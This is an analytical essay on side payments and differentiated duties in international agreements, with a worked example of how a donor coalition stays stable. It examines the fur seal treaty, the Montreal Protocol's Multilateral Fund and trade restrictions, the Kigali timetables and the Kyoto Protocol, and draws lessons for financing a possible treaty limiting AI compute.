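An invented example shows how a group of donors can stay together without any commitment. Twenty outsiders could join an agreement that would cost each of them 2 and bring each a benefit of 0.5. Each therefore needs a payment of 1.5 to join, for a total of 30. There are a few donor states, and each values every new member at 0.6, so each donor gains 12 if all twenty join.

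| Donors | Cost to each | Net gain to each | What one gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | −3 | – |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12 |

Two donors would not fund the scheme, because each would pay 15 for a benefit of 12. With three donors, each would pay 10 and come out 2 ahead, so they would fund it. None of the three gains by leaving, since the other two would then stop paying and no outsider would join. With four donors, each comes out 4.5 ahead, but any one of them could leave and get the full 12 while the other three pay, so one leaves and the group returns to three.

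The transfer condition gives the same answer. Three donors gain 36 in total and the new members lose 30 before payment, which leaves 6. No member would get anything by leaving alone, so the condition holds. With four donors, the total is 48 − 30 = 18, but the payoffs the four donors would get by leaving alone add up to 48, so the condition fails.

If states cared more about the problem, fewer of them would pay. If each donor valued a new member at 0.8, two could fund the scheme, each paying 15 for a benefit of 16, and a third donor would leave. If one state valued each new member at 1.6, it would pay the whole 30 for a benefit of 32, and every other state could benefit without paying. An AI agreement in which the United States cared far more than China about havens might be easy to finance, but Americans might still ask why China paid nothing.

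How much the outsiders receive depends on bargaining. Each is worth 1.8 to the three donors together, so an outsider that needs only 1.5 might hold out for more. If all twenty got 1.8, the payments would total 36 and the donors would gain nothing from the scheme. A payment based only on incremental cost would also be too high. It would give each outsider 2, when the outsider needs only 1.5, and three donors would refuse to fund it because 2 exceeds the 1.8 they gain.

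### The state that would have joined anyway

Suppose a twenty-first outsider also bears a cost of 2 but gains 2.2 from joining. Without payments, it would join and be 0.2 better off. Once it sees the others receiving 1.5, it can claim that it needs compensation too. If the donors believe it and pay it the same amount, it ends up 1.7 better off.

The donors would rather pay this state 1.5 than lose it, because its membership is worth 1.8 to them. Their bill rises from 30 to 31.5 for membership they would otherwise have had for free. If ten such states did the same, the donors would waste 15.

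This is the holdout problem, which arises when donors cannot tell which states would join unpaid, or when a treaty promises the same amount to everyone in a category. If donors knew that the twenty-first state gained 2.2, they could refuse to pay and it would still join. In AI, a government can point to inspection costs and lost data-centre contracts, but it can easily understate its fear of an uncontrolled model because outsiders can hardly measure that fear. It could even announce plans for a large data centre so that donors would pay it to limit the project.

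*Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) shows how a coalition can shrink when countries expect to be paid to cut emissions while staying outside it. In the paper's model, staying out harms a country, for example by damaging its reputation or excluding it from trade deals, and the harm grows as more countries sign. That pressure can produce a large coalition without any payments. The members may then gain by paying the remaining outsiders to cut emissions, with just enough compensation to leave them no worse off.

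Countries that expect this offer have less reason to sign, since signatories pay and outsiders receive. In an example with 100 countries, 54 sign when payments are impossible and only three sign when they are allowed. If the ideal cut in emissions is 60%, the 54 signatories cut the world total by around 18%, while three signatories paying everyone else cut it by about 2%. With eight countries or fewer, all of them sign whether or not payments are allowed.

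Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge argue that this result depends critically on the assumed pressure to join. They have a point, because without that pressure there would be no large coalition for payments to undermine. But Hoel and Schneider also assume that paying outsiders does not make staying out more acceptable. If it did, even fewer countries would sign.

The two models also differ in who gets paid. In Hoel and Schneider's model, members pay countries that remain outside the agreement, while in Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's, members pay only each other. An AI fund that paid non-members to limit their data centres would give governments a reason not to sign. A fund reserved for members would remove that reason, though a state that meant to join anyway could still hold out for a larger share.

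### The fur seal treaty

In the late nineteenth century, hunting at sea brought the fur seals of the North Pacific close to extinction. American officials seized Canadian sealing ships, and the United States and Britain took the dispute to arbitration in 1893, which failed to save the seals, as *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* (2024) recounts. The United States, Japan, Russia and Britain, acting for Canada, settled the matter by treaty in 1911.

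The *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911) banned citizens of all four countries from hunting seals at sea, except indigenous hunters using canoes and traditional methods. It also set how the owner of each herd would divide the skins.

| Herd | United States | Canada | Japan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American islands | 70% | 15% | 15% | – |
| Russian islands | – | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Japanese islands | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

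Canada had no herd and only received skins. Japan received skins from the two large herds and gave up some from its own smaller herd. The owners could share skins and still benefit because hunting at sea was wasteful. FAO's *Chapter 4. International Environmental Agreements Reconsidered* explains that once hunting took place only on land, each owner had a reason to manage its herd well. That increased the total number of skins available, as the transfer condition requires.

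The negotiators also dealt with the risk that the United States would stop the killing, which would make Canada's and Japan's 15% shares worthless. The convention guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 American skins a year, or $10,000 in a year when the United States banned commercial killing. Both guarantees could lapse if the American herd fell below 100,000 seals. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, as an advance that it would recover by keeping some of their later skins. Most of the reward therefore arrived year by year and depended on the survival of the herds.

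Sharing the skins was one of five reasons Barrett gives for the treaty's success in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*. The others were the ban on hunting at sea and measures to enforce participation, enforce compliance and deter newcomers. The United States, Japan and Russia had to patrol the waters around their herds. Any party could seize a ship caught hunting, although the ship's own country would try the crew. FAO's chapter also credits a rule from a later treaty, signed in 1957, under which a violation could end the whole agreement within months. The 1911 convention bound its members for fifteen years, after which any of them could end it with a year's notice. It lasted until 1941, when Japan withdrew.

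Four governments could watch each other and count skins far more easily than two hundred could monitor each other's chips. They also had to keep other countries from taking up the hunt, whether to sell the skins or to demand a share for stopping. The convention therefore closed the four members' ports to ships hunting seals at sea and closed their markets to skins without an official certificate. Those markets included London, whose prices the convention used to value the skins.

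## Did money bring developing countries into the ozone treaty?

The Montreal Protocol used the same two inducements as the fur seal convention: its members restricted trade with outsiders from the start, and in 1990 they added a fund for developing countries. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, but the two inducements came so close together that it is hard to tell how much the fund contributed to this. Supporters of side payments still often cite the treaty as proof that they work.

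The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light. The main chemicals damaging it were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The version of the treaty signed in September 1987 required rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1999.

### Why China and India stayed out

The original Article 5 offered the ten-year grace period to any developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year, if it stayed below that level throughout. Diplomats still call the countries that qualify "Article 5 countries".

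Delegates from developing countries complained that this ceiling was 70% below what rich countries used. But it left very large countries a lot of room. China and India had about two billion people between them in 1990, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986. At the time they used far less. The treaty's 60 members already accounted for over 90% of production and consumption, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The members wanted China and India to join mainly because of what the two countries might produce later.

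Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the treaty. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reconstruct the debate from interviews with officials. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared for its CFC plants, most of which were new. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because treaty members would not buy Chinese refrigerators containing CFCs if China stayed out.

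China's ministries eventually agreed that the country would stay out until the treaty promised financial and technical aid. The 1987 text made no specific promise of such aid. China and India then campaigned together for an international fund. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the cost, and that poorer countries had more urgent problems at home.

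### The London bargain

The treaty's members met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end CFC use by 2000. They also created the Multilateral Fund, with a budget of $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million in reserve, $40 million to be added if China joined and $40 million if India did. Britain pledged $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the meeting that newly industrialising countries needed incentives to skip CFCs, and singled out two that had over a third of the world's population.

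Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, told Parliament a few days later that the Indian and Chinese delegations had promised to recommend joining (Hansard 1990). China joined on 14 June 1991, and within a week the members raised the fund's budget to $200 million (Hansard 1991). India joined on 19 June 1992, which released the other $40 million.

The bargain made each side's promise depend on the other's. A developing country could get money only if it joined, drew up a national plan and reported its consumption every year. The amended Article 5 states that developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" the money and technology they receive. A country that cannot comply because that support has fallen short can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem.

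Donors were slow to pay. By June 1991 the fund had received only $12.7 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), and a year later many countries still owed their contributions. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts thought donors had lost interest once the developing countries had joined. Chinese officials had the same worry and pushed to phase out the chemicals ahead of the deadlines, while money was still available.

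### What the fund pays for

The fund covers "all agreed incremental costs", in the words of UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the London decision that set it up. Rich members contribute in proportion to their UN dues. An Executive Committee approves the spending, with seven members from developing countries and seven from the other parties. If the parties cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other. Recipients therefore have much more influence than non-frontier states would have under MIRI's draft AI treaty.

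An agency such as the World Bank prepares each project with the government, and the fund's secretariat checks the costs before the committee decides. For a factory, the calculation is roughly

incremental cost = (new equipment + extra running costs − savings) × share owned in developing countries.

Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1.2 million of new equipment, pays $300,000 more for substitute chemicals during the short period that the fund covers, and saves $100,000 on materials. The net cost is $1.4 million. If an American company owns a quarter of the factory, the fund will pay at most $1.05 million. If the factory used 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, that payment comes to $10.50 per kilogram, which is under the ceiling of $13.76 that the committee set for household refrigerators in 1995.

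The fund would not pay for everything developing countries wanted. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* describes an Indian institute's $2.8 million plan to make HFC-134a, a CFC substitute, using its own process. The fund's officials ruled the plan ineligible because it would build a new plant rather than replace an old one. The article concludes that the fund would help India only if it bought technology from multinational companies. The rule stopped governments from billing donors for ordinary industrial growth, but it also favoured the companies that already made the substitutes.

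India's own estimate of its costs was far higher than the funding it received. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* puts the net cost of India's programme at about $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved some $24 million in four years. The gap partly reflects timing, because India's grace period had years to run and most of the spending still lay ahead.

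### Closing India's CFC plants

The largest payments went to the companies that made the chemicals. In 1999 the Executive Committee met in Beijing to decide how much India should receive for ending CFC production. India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole* reports that India had lowered its demand to $101 million, that donors would not go above $59 million, and that the two sides settled on $82 million. China had already been promised $150 million for its larger industry.

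| | Total | Annual production | Payment per kilogram of annual production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' offer to India | $59 million | 23,000 tonnes | $2.57 |
| India's demand | $101 million | 23,000 tonnes | $4.39 |
| India's settlement | $82 million | 23,000 tonnes | $3.57 |
| China's settlement | $150 million | 50,000 tonnes | $3.00 |

The settlement was only $2 million above the midpoint between the offer and the demand, which suggests that haggling mattered at least as much as accounting. The two sides could count tonnes, but they had to argue about the profit the plants would have made over the next ten years. India also got about a fifth more per kilogram than China.

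India would receive $12 million immediately, $22 million over the next two years, and then $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. Its CFC production had to fall on a fixed schedule, and auditors checked production before each instalment. Paying in stages gave India a reason to keep complying after signing. India stopped making CFCs for general use in August 2008, 17 months early.

### What the fund has spent

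The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, but actual spending has been lower because unspent money carries over and is counted again in the next budget. The United States has been the largest contributor, paying about a quarter of the total in the 1990s, according to *International Environment*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By May 1997 the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in more than 100 countries, including almost $150 million for China.

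In November 2026 the members met in Kigali and agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion. The agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of that.

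The Secretariat calls the package adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short of real needs. According to the campaign group EIA, the United States argued at the previous year's meeting that the last budget was too high and that the committee would probably approve little more than half of it. About a third of that budget, $335 million, was left over, which gives the American argument some support. But developing countries accepted later limits on the understanding that money would follow, and Article 5 gives them an excuse for missing those limits if the money does not come.

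### Was it the money or the trade restrictions?

Many developing countries joined before the fund existed. Of the 54 members represented in London in 1990, 23, including Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria, were on the treaty's list of developing countries. Some may have expected money to follow, because the members had agreed in 1989 that developing countries would need it. But nobody had promised them a particular sum, and with a ten-year grace period they had little to lose by joining.

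A few developing countries stayed in the treaty with neither money nor a grace period. In 1991 the members found that Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates used too much of the chemicals per person to qualify under Article 5, according to the UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*. For the time being, all four had the same duties as rich countries. A port like Singapore still had reason to stay, because trade with the other members was worth more to it than a share of the fund.

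The trade restrictions took effect in stages. From 1990 members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export these chemicals to non-members or import refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. Members did not ban goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, because they decided that customs officers could not enforce such a ban.

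A country could avoid these restrictions without joining if it proved that it was obeying the treaty's limits. In 1992 the members exempted Colombia on this ground while its ratification was pending. The restrictions pushed even governments that could not join towards compliance. Taiwan, for example, ended CFC use on the rich countries' timetable to protect its exports.

China was exposed to these restrictions because its refrigerator makers wanted to export and because it imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991. By 1997, Chinese factories had cut the import share to 5%. If China had stayed out of the treaty, it could therefore have supplied itself within a few years, but it would still have lost export markets.

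Scholars differ on how much the money mattered relative to the trade restrictions. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in 1987, argues in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the trade restrictions were in effect the treaty's only means of enforcement, but he also thought developing countries would need tangible aid to give up their growing use of CFCs. In "The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund: Partial Success Story" (1996), Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman give more weight to the money. They credit the fund with bringing in the large developing countries, but find that it worked slowly and that donors and recipients fought over which costs to count.

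Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) gives the threat of lost trade a larger role than money. He argues that compensation could cover a developing country's cost of joining, but only the loss of trade would make it worse off for staying out. The threat was credible because members that kept trading with outsiders would have lost production to them. It also grew stronger as more countries joined, since each new member left outsiders with one less market. In Barrett's view, the money made the threat fair, because rich countries could hardly punish poor ones for refusing to pay for a problem the rich had caused.

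Donors also had unusually good reasons to pay. Barrett cites a 1988 US government study which found that the United States would gain about $1.3 trillion from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, at a cost of $21 billion. In theory, such a strong asymmetry between countries makes payments affordable.

Giving up CFCs also became cheaper for recipients. Companies such as DuPont had begun to sell substitutes and wanted every market to switch to them. Some users found they could save money by switching. By 1991, Mexico was removing CFCs from aerosols faster than some rich countries were. Cheap substitutes made joining easier and reduced the amount the fund had to pay, which helps explain both the treaty's wide membership and the fund's modest budgets.

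China's later behaviour helps to separate these explanations, because money was much less persuasive when China could not tell what compliance would cost. In 1992 the members added methyl bromide, a pesticide, to the treaty through a new amendment. China did not ratify it until 2003, even though the same fund existed. Zhao and Ortolano explain that the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly opposed the amendment because nobody had shown that the alternatives would work in Chinese conditions. China needed aid to test them before it could decide, but it could not get more of that aid until it had ratified.

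There is little statistical evidence on the fund's effect. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in "The voluntary provision of a pure public good", analysed CFC cuts in 61 countries in the late 1980s. They found that countries had mostly done what they would have chosen to do anyway, and that richer and freer countries cut more. Their data end in 1989, before the fund existed, so they cannot show whether it changed anything, but they suggest that the treaty's early success owed little to payments.

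China's decision to join is the best evidence that money mattered. Its government made aid a condition of joining, helped negotiate the fund and joined within a year of getting it. Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the "dominant incentive" for complying, but they also list China's wish to look responsible abroad and its environmental agency's wish to gain authority at home. The fund probably brought China and India in earlier than trade pressure alone would have. Most of the smaller countries, which produced no CFCs and could wait ten years before cutting their use, would probably have joined without the fund.

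### Russia's missed deadline

The treaty's two categories did not fit the former Soviet states. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had the same duties as rich countries, but their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. In 1995 they warned that they would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. They could not draw on the Multilateral Fund and were supposed to pay into it.

The other members responded by supporting international funding for Russia's phase-out and, over Russia's objections, allowing it to export the chemicals only to a group of former Soviet neighbours. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund that donors had created in 1991, spent well over $100 million in the region and required countries to ratify the London amendment first. Several governments also contributed to a scheme that paid Russia to close its CFC plants, and production there ended in December 2000,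 almost five years late.

Russia had joined the treaty without a side payment but turned out to need one to comply. CFCs from its factories were also being smuggled into countries that had already banned them. The grace period for developing countries added to the smuggling problem, because their factories could still make CFCs legally. China became the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals after rich countries stopped making them, and by 1997 it was producing 34% of the world's total and exporting some of its output to South-East Asia.

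### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 the treaty had banned nearly all CFC production worldwide. Stephen Montzka and colleagues found in "An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11" (2018) that someone was still making CFC-11. After 2012, its concentration in the air fell only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production.

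"Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations" (Rigby et al., 2019) traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The study used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with wind patterns, to work out where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and this increase accounted for at least 40% of the global rise. EIA investigators had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

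The fund had paid China to close its registered plants, and China had closed them, but the payment did not remove the profit from opening unregistered ones. After the discovery, Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and destroyed illegal production equipment. Later measurements showed that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes by 2019, roughly their level before the increase, and that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year.

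Detection depended on two monitoring stations that happened to be downwind. Much of the world has no such coverage, and the treaty's members have struggled to fill the gaps. In July 2026 the fund's committee approved pilot monitoring projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). In Kigali four months later, the members failed to agree on how new stations should operate. EcoPortal reports that potential host countries worried about legal liability and control over their data. The air also contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. Members have agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more research.

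### Separate timetables under the Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the older chemicals. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they trap heat, so in 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to reduce them as well. This amendment sets two timetables for developing countries. The later one covers India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states, several of which are rich but very hot and depend heavily on air conditioning. China and most other developing countries follow the earlier one.

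| | Most rich countries | Most developing countries | India, Gulf states and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| First limit | 90% of baseline from 2019 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| First cut | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Russia and four other former Soviet states also received a slightly easier start than the rest of the rich group. The amendment tailors obligations to countries' circumstances more closely than the original treaty did. It also keeps both earlier inducements, since the Multilateral Fund pays for the transition and members must stop trading HFCs with non-members from 2033.

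Negotiators in 2016 chose baseline years that were still in the future, which gave developing countries an incentive to use more HFCs during those years and so raise their later limits. Developing countries' production and consumption of HFCs began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). That was the first year after the larger group's baseline period ended. The timing fits the incentive, though companies may also have been preparing for the limit that began in 2024. The baseline period for India and the Gulf states ends this month.

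The early results are otherwise good. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and nearly every member has met its first target. The fund has approved plans for 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million, an average of about $1.9 million each. The larger reductions and most of the expense are still to come.

### Could anyone calculate incremental cost in AI?

The fund could calculate incremental costs because the changes in a CFC project were easy to specify. A factory used a known quantity of a chemical, engineers could price the equipment for a substitute, and the factory would go on making refrigerators. The fund had nothing more to pay once the factory had converted. The hardest negotiations concerned plants that had to close, like India's, where the two sides had to estimate lost profits.

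AI is most like the ozone case in its hardware, which governments can count. Donors could work out the cost of keeping a chip register, training customs officers or escorting inspectors. The Multilateral Fund pays for similar work through the ozone offices it supports in developing countries.

Lost business would be harder to price. If Malaysia barred large training runs, a data centre there might rent the same chips to customers who only run existing models, and an auditor could compare the two rents. But the operator could exaggerate what its lost customers would have paid, and demand for computing changes much faster than demand for refrigerators. A baseline would have to use past chip stocks, because using future stocks would reward governments for buying chips before the limit took effect, as the Kigali baselines rewarded the use of HFCs.

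A ban on training frontier models has no equivalent of a substitute refrigerant. India could give up CFCs and still have a refrigerator industry, but a country that gave up frontier training might depend on American or Chinese models for as long as the ban lasted. Engineers could not estimate the cost of that dependence, and inspections would have to be funded for years after a factory conversion would have been complete. The parties would have to negotiate a sum, as they did in Beijing in 1999, but without a tonnage to base it on.

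## Did lighter duties for developing countries weaken the climate treaties?

The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years and then held them to limits of their own. Climate negotiators borrowed the idea of lighter duties in 1992 but set no date for tightening them. US senators made this their main objection to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and critics have blamed differentiated obligations for the protocol's failures ever since.

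### What CBDR means in law

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) got its name at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) gives two reasons why developed countries bear a special responsibility: the pressure their societies put on the environment, and the technology and money they have. These reasons can lead to different duties, because responsibility for past damage remains even if a country becomes poorer, while duties based on means should grow with a country's income.

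In a written statement at Rio, the American delegation agreed that rich countries should lead, but only because of their wealth and experience. It rejected any reading that made them liable for damage or reduced the responsibilities of developing countries.

The United Nations (1992) climate convention, signed at the same summit, adds the words "and respective capabilities" to the principle. Its preamble notes that most past and current emissions came from developed countries, and that developing countries' share would grow as they met their needs.

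CBDR alone doesn't commit any country to anything specific. The Rio Declaration isn't binding, and the convention's article on principles describes what parties "should" do. The next article sets out specific duties, using lists of countries. All parties must report their emissions and draw up climate programmes. Annex I countries (the rich countries and the former communist states of Europe) also had to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels. A shorter list of rich countries, Annex II, must help pay developing countries' costs. As in the ozone treaty, how far developing countries carry out their duties "will depend" on that support.

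The US Senate approved the convention in October 1992, so it was willing to accept CBDR while the emissions targets were only aims.

### Who had targets under Kyoto

In Berlin in 1995, the convention's members agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for Annex I countries and no new ones for anyone else. The Kyoto Protocol followed in December 1997. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's page *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*, the protocol set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. On average, they had to cut emissions to 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012.

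The targets also varied within the group. Australia could increase its emissions by 8% and Iceland by 10%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, although its emissions had already fallen by more than a third as Soviet industry collapsed. Developing countries had no targets, and China, India and others defeated a draft article that would have let any developing country volunteer for one.

The shares in the table are approximate. They cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, and come from the Global Carbon Project, a research network.

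| | Kyoto target | Share of world CO₂, 1990 | Share of world CO₂, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −7%, never ratified | 23% | 15% |
| Today's 27 EU members | mostly −8% | 17% | 9% |
| Russia | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Japan | −6% | 5% | 4% |
| China | none | 11% | 28% |
| India | none | 3% | 6% |

World carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half over these 22 years, and China accounted for roughly 60% of the increase. Even if every country with a target had met it exactly, world emissions would still have risen steeply.

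### The case against differentiation

On 25 July 1997, before the Kyoto talks began, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any new treaty that set limits for Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was non-binding and had 65 sponsors, according to a newspaper column by the Republican politician Jack Kemp, which the Congressional Record (1997) reprinted on the day of the vote.

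Ratifying a treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. His successor, George W. Bush, rejected it. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), dated 13 March, Bush told four senators, including Hagel, that Kyoto "exempts 80 percent of the world", naming China and India, and would seriously harm the economy. In *Press Release on Global Climate Change* (2001), from that June, Bush put the American share of man-made greenhouse gases at almost 20% and complained that China, the second-largest emitter, had no obligations.

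The American refusal nearly kept the treaty from taking effect, because its members had to include countries responsible for 55% of Annex I's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17%, so without the Americans the treaty needed Russia. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, and Kyoto took effect in February 2005. Russia's target was also so loose that it could expect to have emission rights to sell, so Kyoto gave some of its most generous terms to a country that formally had heavy duties.

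Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 with a target of cutting emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 its emissions were about 17% above that level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave. He argued that Kyoto could not work without the United States and China, and that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on other countries' emission credits. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, two weeks before the end of the period its target covered.

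Others stayed in the protocol but refused a second round of targets. Japan announced in 2010 that it would not accept new targets, again because the largest emitters had none, and Russia and New Zealand also declined. The second round, for 2013 to 2020, covered only about a seventh of world emissions. The amendment that established it took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

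### Would equal duties have worked better?

Supporters of Kyoto's design reply that developing countries would not have accepted binding limits in 1997. The average American then emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with less than three for the average person in China and about one in India. China and India blocked even voluntary targets for poorer countries, fearing they would set a precedent. A treaty with equal duties would probably have lost most of its members without gaining American ratification.

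The Senate objected to developing countries having no targets, but its Byrd–Hagel resolution would have allowed them lighter ones. The resolution called for commitments "to limit or reduce" emissions, so a cap on China's emissions set well above their level at the time might have met the condition. A later start, such as the ozone treaty's ten-year delay, might not have met it, because the resolution required developing countries' commitments to apply in the same period as those of developed countries.

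There is also good evidence that American domestic politics would have blocked ratification whatever China did. In the same letter of March 2001, Bush abandoned his campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power stations, which required nothing of developing countries. *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (Coon 2001) reports with approval that he also cited the energy crisis and doubts about the science. In October 2003 the Senate voted 55–43 against a bill from John McCain and Joe Lieberman that would only have returned emissions from much of the economy to their 2000 level by 2010. Its 43 supporters were 24 short of the 67 needed to ratify a treaty. Some opponents might have accepted limits if China had too, but it is hard to believe that 24 would have.

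The Senate's unanimous vote in 1997 is weaker evidence than it looks. Senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, could vote for the resolution to improve American bargaining power, while those who wanted no treaty could vote for it because they expected developing countries to refuse to limit their emissions.

China's lighter duties explain even less of Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto. Canada's main trading partner and competitor was the United States, which Kyoto's negotiators had meant to include. Canada had also done little to meet its target for years before it left, while its oil sands production grew.

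The more convincing criticism is that the lists were hard to change. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar all counted as developing countries in 1992, and rising incomes would not automatically move them to Annex I. A country that moved voluntarily would take on new duties and get little in return. Errors were also hard to correct. Turkey was placed on both Annex I and Annex II because it belonged to the OECD, although it was much poorer than most other members. It stayed out of the convention until 2004, after the parties had removed it from Annex II.

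The historical argument for the lists has also weakened. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) compared the main emissions datasets back to 1850.

| Measure | Share of the 42 Annex I countries |
|---|---|
| All greenhouse gases since 1850 | 49–51% |
| CO₂ since 1850, excluding land use | 62% |
| All greenhouse gases since 1990 | 36–39% |

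The 23 countries in Annex II account for only 36–39% of all greenhouse gases emitted since 1850. When Beynon asked dozens of colleagues and contacts, including climate negotiators, virtually all guessed at least 60%. China now ranks second to the United States in cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, ahead of the EU, according to Mongabay India's *India recorded world's largest absolute rise in emissions, finds UNEP* (2025). These totals are not adjusted for population, and the average Indian still emits less than the world average. A list based on past emissions would still give India lighter duties, but lighter duties for China would be much harder to defend.

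### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

In "Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period", Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) examined the final data for the 36 countries that took full part. All 36 complied, although nine emitted more than their targets allowed and had to buy credits. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed, but 2.2 billion tonnes of that was "hot air", the surplus that Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had received because their economies had shrunk. Compliance alone is therefore very weak evidence of what the treaty changed.

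Economists have tried to estimate what emissions would have been without Kyoto. "Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?" (Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso, 2016) compared 170 countries from 1992 to 2009 and found that those with targets emitted about 7% less carbon dioxide than those without, after allowing for income, population and other differences. "The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success" (Nada Maamoun, 2019) also found a reduction of about 7%. It used a synthetic control, which estimates what a country would have emitted without a target from the emissions of countries that had no target and had followed a similar path before the treaty.

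In "Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies," Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) applied the same general method to individual large emitters and found very little evidence of any reduction. Almost every rich country had a target, so the countries without one are mostly poorer, with faster-growing industries. Because so few of them are comparable, the answer depends a lot on which ones are included in the comparison.

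Countries that planned to cut emissions anyway may also have been more willing to ratify, which would make the targets look more effective than they were. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) tried to remove this bias in "Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations", using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. They predicted ratification from membership of the International Criminal Court, which reflects a government's willingness to join treaties but should not directly affect its emissions. They also found that targets cut domestic emissions by about 7%. But the carbon footprint of those countries' consumption did not fall, because imports made up the difference. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points.

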